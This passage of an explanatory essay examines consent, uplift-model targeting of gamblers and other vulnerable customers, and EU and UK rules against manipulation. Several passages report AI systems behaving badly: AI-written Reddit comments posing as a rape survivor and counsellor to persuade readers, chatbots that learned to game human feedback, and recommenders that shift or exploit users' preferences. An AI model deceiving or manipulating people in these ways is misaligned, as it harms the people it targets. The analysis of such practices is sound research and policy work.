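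These percentages are invented, but RTM's case shows why the rates could differ in this direction. The High Court accepted that he wanted the marketing, perhaps even craved it. A company can also ask for consent when the customer is impatient to place a bet, or make "reject" hard to find, as in the dark-pattern experiments. But the objective test restricts such designs, since a company must not mislead people about their choices or make refusal unduly difficult.

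Refusing seems to help people who manage it, based on the Australian betting trial. But everyone in that trial had already agreed in principle to opt out, so it can't show how many problem gamblers would opt out if a company simply offered them the choice.

### Scores learned from other people

An experiment's results can be used to score people who never took part in it. If the casino learns from 1,000 volunteers that late-night depositors respond strongly to bonuses, it only needs to know that a new customer deposits late at night to predict that he will too.

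His refusal to take part would make almost no difference to that prediction. In the earlier example with 14,100 recipients, removing one person changes the group's purchase rate by at most 0.007 percentage points. Each person could reasonably conclude that their own participation doesn't matter, but the combined data of those who agree let the company predict how everyone else will behave. Meta's Incremental Attribution does this on a large scale, using past advertisers' experiments.

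He can still refuse to let the company use his own data, and under the GDPR scoring him is a separate use that needs its own legal basis. But the company will keep whatever records it needs to run his account, and these may be enough to score him. The Court of Appeal found no evidence that Sky Betting used cookies for the direct marketing RTM complained about. Sky Betting built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. If RTM had rejected every cookie, he would probably have received much the same emails.

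Consent is a poor tool here because it treats the data as belonging to one person. But the company learns a pattern shared by many people, and no individual can withdraw it.

### Experiments without specific consent

Participants often do not know that they are in these experiments. The best-known example is the emotional contagion study that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts in the news feeds of 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. That policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern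 about whether people had been able to consent or opt out.

The effect was tiny, and Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw. One defence is that a company that changes its news feed for everyone without testing the change needs no special permission and learns nothing about the harm. Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy on its own. Holdout groups are the only reliable way to find out whether a message hurts people, so a strict consent rule could leave companies knowing less about the harm they cause. Asking for consent also changes the result, because volunteers may respond differently from people who decline.

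This defence works only if doing the same thing to people would be acceptable outside an experiment. It does not cover what researchers at the University of Zurich did on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. They secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts' false identities included a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. They falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

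The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. In their draft results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, but the personalized ones were hardly more persuasive than the generic ones. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish. People in the forum had agreed to hear opposing arguments, which is more than most targets of persuasion have done, but not to invented life stories or to the use of AI to predict from their past posts what would persuade them.

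### Explicit consent for political advertising

The EU has gone furthest in requiring consent for targeting. Its regulation on political advertising, which took full effect on 10 October 2025, allows companies to use personal data to target or deliver online political ads only under three conditions. The company must have collected the data from the person concerned. That person must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. And the company may not profile people using especially sensitive data, such as their ethnicity, health or political opinions, even if they agree. The regulation also forbids targeting people who are more than a year below voting age.

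These conditions answer some of the objections above. Ticking a general box for "personalised content" is not enough, and a campaign can't buy a list of voters' characteristics from a data broker. In the EU, the racial targeting in Working America's North Carolina campaign would be unlawful online, and so would an ordinary support score that relied on people's known political opinions. But the conditions do not require the advertisement to be honest, and a campaign can still score someone who has consented using a model fitted to other people's responses, as long as it avoids sensitive data.

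The largest platforms chose not to ask for consent. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. They objected to the consent rule, but also to the regulation's broad definition of political advertising and its duties to label ads and disclose who paid for them.

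The regulation therefore ended most paid political targeting on these platforms without showing how many voters would have agreed to it. It also ended untargeted political ads there, which the consent rule would have allowed. Voters stopped getting some manipulative messages, but also some useful ones, similar to the mailing that told Oregon voters about their senator's record on abortion. Politicians can still post for free, and the platforms' algorithms still decide who sees those posts.

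### The case for relying on consent

The best argument for the objective test is that the alternative could be worse for the people it is meant to protect. To be sure that customers truly wanted what they agreed to, a company would have to profile them more intrusively to assess their mental state. It would also make many mistakes. Suppose 5% of customers are compulsive gamblers, and a model correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 customers, it would flag 45 compulsive gamblers and 95 other people. About two thirds of the people whose consent the company rejected would be able to give it.

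Adults also deserve respect for choices that others think foolish, and a rule that cancels their agreement whenever someone judges their motives unhealthy would treat them like children. An objective test gives companies a standard they can meet and customers a clear right to say no. It can also catch bad practice without proof of anyone's state of mind. For example, SCL notes that the Information Commissioner reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 because some of its advertising cookies started working before visitors had made any choice.

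These are good reasons not to let a customer's hidden addiction undo his consent after the fact, but weaker reasons for letting a company keep marketing to someone its own records suggest is addicted. If the model above wrongly flags 95 people, they miss some bonus offers, a small loss compared with what an addict can lose. The argument from respect also applies mainly to the choice to gamble, and a company can stop sending RTM offers without overriding that choice. As the High Court pointed out, online casinos do not need to market to their customers in order to let them gamble.

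## Rules and designs aimed at the harm itself

A company can obtain valid consent, treat every group alike and still make its money from people who cannot resist its offers. Some laws prohibit such exploitation directly, even when the person has consented. A company can also build a similar limit into its own targeting rule.

### The two bans in the EU AI Act

Two of the bans in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, concern manipulation. Both took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably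 likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* recommend reading the bans narrowly.

Suppose the invented casino trains a causal forest on its deposit records. The bonus offer is honest, and nobody designed the model to find addicts, but it assigns all 500 bonuses to compulsive gamblers. The model would almost certainly count as an AI system, since the Act's definition covers most machine learning.

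It is harder to say that the casino uses a manipulative technique. The guidelines treat ordinary personalized advertising as lawful, and an openly offered bonus looks like ordinary advertising. But they describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. One of their examples is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. An uplift model that includes the time of day could identify such moments without inferring anyone's emotions.

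The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques because these "game" the human feedback used in training, as the chatbots trained on simulated ratings did. However, the ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate preventive measures. A chatbot developer could cite its sycophancy tests as such a measure, although similar tests missed the selective harm that Williams and colleagues found.

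Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it protects only people with the listed vulnerabilities. Over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment can count, but loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it. Compulsive gambling would have to qualify as a disability, meaning a long-term impairment, and whether it does is debatable.

The prohibition applies only if the company also exploits the vulnerability. Under the guidelines, aiming predatory financial products at desperate people in poor postcodes is exploitation, but a system that affects poor people more because of biased training data is not automatically exploitative. The casino's model fits neither description. Nobody chose to target compulsive gamblers, and the model selected them because it correctly estimated that they respond most, not because of faulty data. The guidelines add that a company exploits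 people in a vulnerable economic situation if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, but does not correct it. Ignorance is not a complete defence, because harm that the company could reasonably have foreseen also matters.

The guidelines exempt targeting based on variables that don't correlate with membership of a vulnerable group, such as the brand of someone's phone or the size of their city. The exemption is easy to apply to one variable at a time, but a model with 139 characteristics, the number Uber used, could combine many weak predictors of debt into a good one.

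A company's own experiment can help prove that its system changed people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(a) requires that people take a decision "they would not have otherwise taken", which is what a treatment effect measures. The casino's records would show that its bonus caused 100 extra deposits. The article also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, which the deposit records can't show. Article 5(1)(b) drops this requirement because the people it protects are already less able to make such decisions. Authorities normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but they may consider a specific individual if the manipulation is highly personalized. The English Court of Appeal refused to consider the specific individual when it decided what counts as consent.

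The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most commercial manipulation. An addict's loss of thousands of euros to a casino would meet it. A false countdown clock that costs 100,000 shoppers €5 each, or €500,000 in total, probably would not, because the effect on each person must be material. Authorities can take account of losses that accumulate, and can treat a loss as significant for a vulnerable person even if it would not be for others. Forgotten subscriptions are still a poor fit for either ban, because the harm comes from the company using its model to decide whom not to contact.

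No authority appears to have fined anyone under either ban in the 22 months since they took effect. Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a case that concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, not companies that target customers.

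### Limits on profiling for advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, restricts the data that online platforms can use for advertising, although it generally exempts small companies. A platform may not show ads based on profiling that uses especially sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions. It also may not profile users for advertising if it is reasonably certain they are minors. Regulators can enforce these rules without proving that an ad manipulated or harmed anyone. In June 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target Europeans by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, after the European Commission asked whether this could reveal sensitive data.

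These limits do little to restrain the casino. It can email its own customers without being an online platform, and neither debt nor impulsiveness is on the list of sensitive data. A platform might break the rule by using records that reveal addiction, which is health data, but a model can rank people by estimated effect without inferring a diagnosis. It is also hard to find out how well platforms prevent harm. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to make this more transparent.

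On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would extend the two advertising limits to companies that aren't platforms. The proposal would also ban manipulative online interfaces and, in some cases, let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

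The Commission's impact assessment favoured a more general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising does not include one. A separate article would prohibit harmful personalized pricing if the company is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would require companies to process additional data to find out. The pricing rule would therefore be less likely to apply to a company that avoided learning which customers were vulnerable.

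The proposal also changes the general definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people in any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. They also note that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so the rules could apply to a feature that keeps people scrolling even if they buy nothing. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that exhaustion, loneliness or financial pressure can change how anyone responds to a company. An uplift model can find people in such temporary states even if their circumstances are not grave enough to meet the definition.

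### Stopping marketing to gamblers at risk

Britain's Gambling Commission has a more direct rule. Since September 2022, it has required online gambling companies to stop marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm and to prevent them from taking up new bonus offers. The regulator doesn't have to show that an offer was manipulative or that a particular customer lost money because of it. The rule came too late to protect RTM, the gambler in the consent case, from the marketing he received in 2017 and 2018.

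However, each company defines for itself what counts as a strong indicator. Suppose the invented casino's definition identifies 90% of its 500 compulsive gamblers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Fifty compulsive gamblers remain on the marketing list. If the uplift model still ranks them first, all 50 get a bonus, which causes ten extra deposits and $2,000 of harm. A stricter definition of "strong" that identifies only 30% of the compulsive gamblers would leave 350 on the list, causing 70 extra deposits and $14,000 of harm. Because the uplift model ranks the gamblers the safeguard missed first, a small gap in the safeguard causes more harm than it would if the casino chose recipients at random.

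Customers can also put themselves on an exclusion list, and British online operators must check a national one called GAMSTOP. Such lists protect people only if companies use them. In March 2022, under earlier rules, the Gambling Commission fined Sky Betting £1.17 million for emailing a free-spins offer to 41,395 people who had excluded themselves from gambling and 249,159 who had opted out of marketing. The regulator's larger penalties have mostly been for companies' failure to notice or respond to signs of harm, often along with weak checks on money laundering.

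### Estimating the effect on welfare

A company can estimate the harm its messages do in the same way that it estimates extra sales. Let W be a measure of how well off a person is after the campaign, such as savings, or a survey answer about whether they regret a purchase. The same randomized experiment then provides two effects:

τ_Y(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

τ_W(x) = E[W(1) − W(0) | X = x]

The first is the commercial effect and the second is the welfare effect. As before, v is the value of a sale, c is the cost of a contact, and Dᵢ is 1 if the company contacts customer i and 0 otherwise. If it can contact at most B people, it solves

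maximize Σ Dᵢ · [v · τ_Y(Xᵢ) − c]

subject to Dᵢ · τ_W(Xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every customer, and Σ Dᵢ ≤ B

In other words, it removes everyone with a negative welfare effect and ranks the rest by commercial effect. Suppose each extra deposit leaves a compulsive gambler $200 worse off but gives any other user $10 worth of enjoyment:

| Type of user | Extra deposits per 100 bonuses | Welfare effect per bonus |
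|---|---|---|
| Compulsive gamblers | 20 | −$40.00 |
| Casual players | 5 | +$0.50 |
| Others | 1 | +$0.10 |

The constrained rule gives all 500 bonuses to casual players. It causes 25 extra deposits instead of 100, but does not harm the compulsive gamblers.

A company might prefer a looser constraint that only requires the total welfare effect not to be negative. It would then rank people by v · τ_Y + λ · τ_W, where λ sets how much profit it will give up for a unit of welfare. But this lets the company offset harm to some people with benefits to others. If the casino had unlimited bonuses, the enjoyment of the 9,500 users who aren't compulsive gamblers would be worth $2,150. The casino could then send bonuses to 53 compulsive gamblers, doing them $2,120 of harm in total, and still meet the constraint.

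Even the stricter constraint protects people only on average within each type. If 99 of every 100 casual players gain $1 from a bonus and one loses $49, the average is still a gain of 50 cents.

### Choosing a measure of welfare

Refunds are quick to measure, but a company can't simply require that a message cause no additional refunds. If customers normally return 10% of what they buy, even an honest announcement that causes 100 extra sales will cause about ten extra refunds. A better measure is the refund rate among the extra sales:

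effect on refunds / effect on sales

If a countdown clock causes 100 extra sales and 40 extra refunds, the ratio of extra refunds to extra sales is 40%, which suggests many of the additional buyers regretted their purchase. This interpretation assumes that the clock puts nobody off buying and doesn't change how often other customers ask for refunds. The ratio also doesn't count people who regret a purchase but never ask for a refund.

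Self-exclusion is a clearer sign of gambling harm, but it is rare and may come months after the bonus. It can also mean someone is getting better, so an offer that prompts a person to quit could look harmful. The results of regret surveys depend on who answers. The Australian betting trial measured harm faster by asking participants about it every 48 hours, but a company would have to keep asking both recipients and holdouts.

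Using customer satisfaction as the measure would be easier, but gameable users give good ratings to systems that harm them.

The noise that affects uplift scores also affects any welfare measure. Suppose the casino tests its bonus on the 500 compulsive gamblers, with 250 recipients and 250 holdouts, and the bonus raises the rate of self-exclusion from 1% to 1.5%. There is about a 38% chance that the recipients will have no more self-exclusions than the holdouts, in which case the bonus will appear harmless. If the casino ran ten such tests on different groups, about four would wrongly pass. Those groups could also have the largest commercial effects, and would then be the first to get bonuses.

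The casino could instead contact people only after showing that the bonus doesn't raise self-exclusion by more than half a percentage point. If the bonus were truly harmless and the usual rate were 1%, an 80% chance of showing this at the usual significance level would require about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.01 · 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 6,200

people in each arm. The casino has only 500 compulsive gamblers, so it could not pass the test for them. It therefore matters a great deal whether a company may contact people until it finds harm, or must first show that contacting them is safe. Combining results from many campaigns or companies would reduce the noise, if the offers were similar enough.

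### Comparing vulnerability across score bands

An audit can detect a problem without estimating any effect on welfare if it compares vulnerability across bands of uplift scores, as proposed earlier for a betting company. The top band should contain as many people as the company intends to contact. Suppose the casino's model can identify only late-night depositors, so the top band is the 600 users who make deposits late at night, of whom 400 are compulsive gamblers. Compulsive gamblers would then make up 67% of the top band and 1% of everyone else. Comparing the top and bottom halves of the ranking instead would give about 9% and 1%, which is still a clear difference but greatly understates how concentrated the bonuses are among compulsive gamblers. The auditor should also repeat the comparison whenever the company changes the message or retrains the model, because different messages may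 work on different people.

A high share of vulnerable people in the top band isn't proof of harm. Deeply indebted people might respond most to an advertisement for free debt advice, and removing them would defeat the advertisement's purpose. After such a result, the company should find out why the message works and measure its effects on those people.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

A welfare constraint on individual messages may miss harm that builds up over many interactions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, who later worked on the simulated-ratings experiments, and colleagues proposed a way to stop recommender systems from making users easier to please. They first used records of what people saw and chose to train a model that predicted how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then defined a range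 of acceptable changes, for example the changes that would have happened without the system's influence. Finally, they trained the recommender to maximize engagement minus a penalty for moving users away from that range:

Σₜ [engagementₜ − ν · distance(uₜ, uₜ^safe)]

Here uₜ represents the user's preferences at step t, uₜ^safe represents the acceptable preferences at that step, and ν sets the size of the penalty.

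In the earlier example of political posts, ten partisan posts produce 6.7 clicks and ten moderate ones produce 5.0, because the first partisan post raises the reader's click rate for later ones from 40% to 70%. If the penalty is ν times the change in her click rate for partisan posts, it is 0.3ν for each of the last nine posts, or 2.7ν in total. The moderate posts then do better if

6.7 − 2.7ν < 5.0, that is, ν > 0.63

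In simulations, Carroll and colleagues found that their model could estimate users' preferences and predict how they would respond to recommenders it had not seen. Recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement. The researchers chose the assumptions about how the simulated users' preferences change, so the results show that the method can work but not how well it would protect real people.

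Choosing the acceptable range is also difficult. A teacher who gets a student interested in history changes the student's preferences, and a large enough penalty would discourage this. The penalty also doesn't protect people who already have weaknesses. The casino can exploit a compulsive gambler without changing what he wants, so the penalty would have to supplement a welfare constraint. It could still catch gradual changes that a filter for individual conversations would miss, such as a chatbot making someone dependent on it.

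### The list an exploiter would want

Most of these protections require someone to find out who is vulnerable, and that information can be misused. The casino's constraint removes people whose two scores show a large commercial effect and a negative welfare effect, so reversing it would produce a list of people who are profitable to target and would be harmed by it. A company that ignores welfare doesn't need this list for its own campaign, since ranking by commercial effect already finds many of the same people. The list would be more useful to a lender or another casino that hasn't run its own experiment.

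A company can reduce this risk by having an outside body hold the list of vulnerable people and tell the marketing team only which customers not to contact. That do-not-contact list still reveals something about each person on it, so the company would have to be forbidden to use it for anything else. An auditor who samples score bands can likewise reduce the risk by publishing only totals. Under either arrangement, someone still has to collect the sensitive data and could leak or misuse it.

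Rules that apply to everyone can protect susceptible people without a list of who they are. The EU's proposed ban on manipulative interfaces would do this, and a British rule that took effect in January 2026 already does, by limiting how much customers must bet before they can withdraw winnings from a bonus. But an honest bonus with fair terms can still harm an addict. If the invented casino gave everyone a bonus, it would do compulsive gamblers $20,000 of harm and give everyone else $2,150 worth of enjoyment. Banning bonuses would prevent that harm without a list, but it would also deprive 9,500 people of a bonus they could have enjoyed safely.
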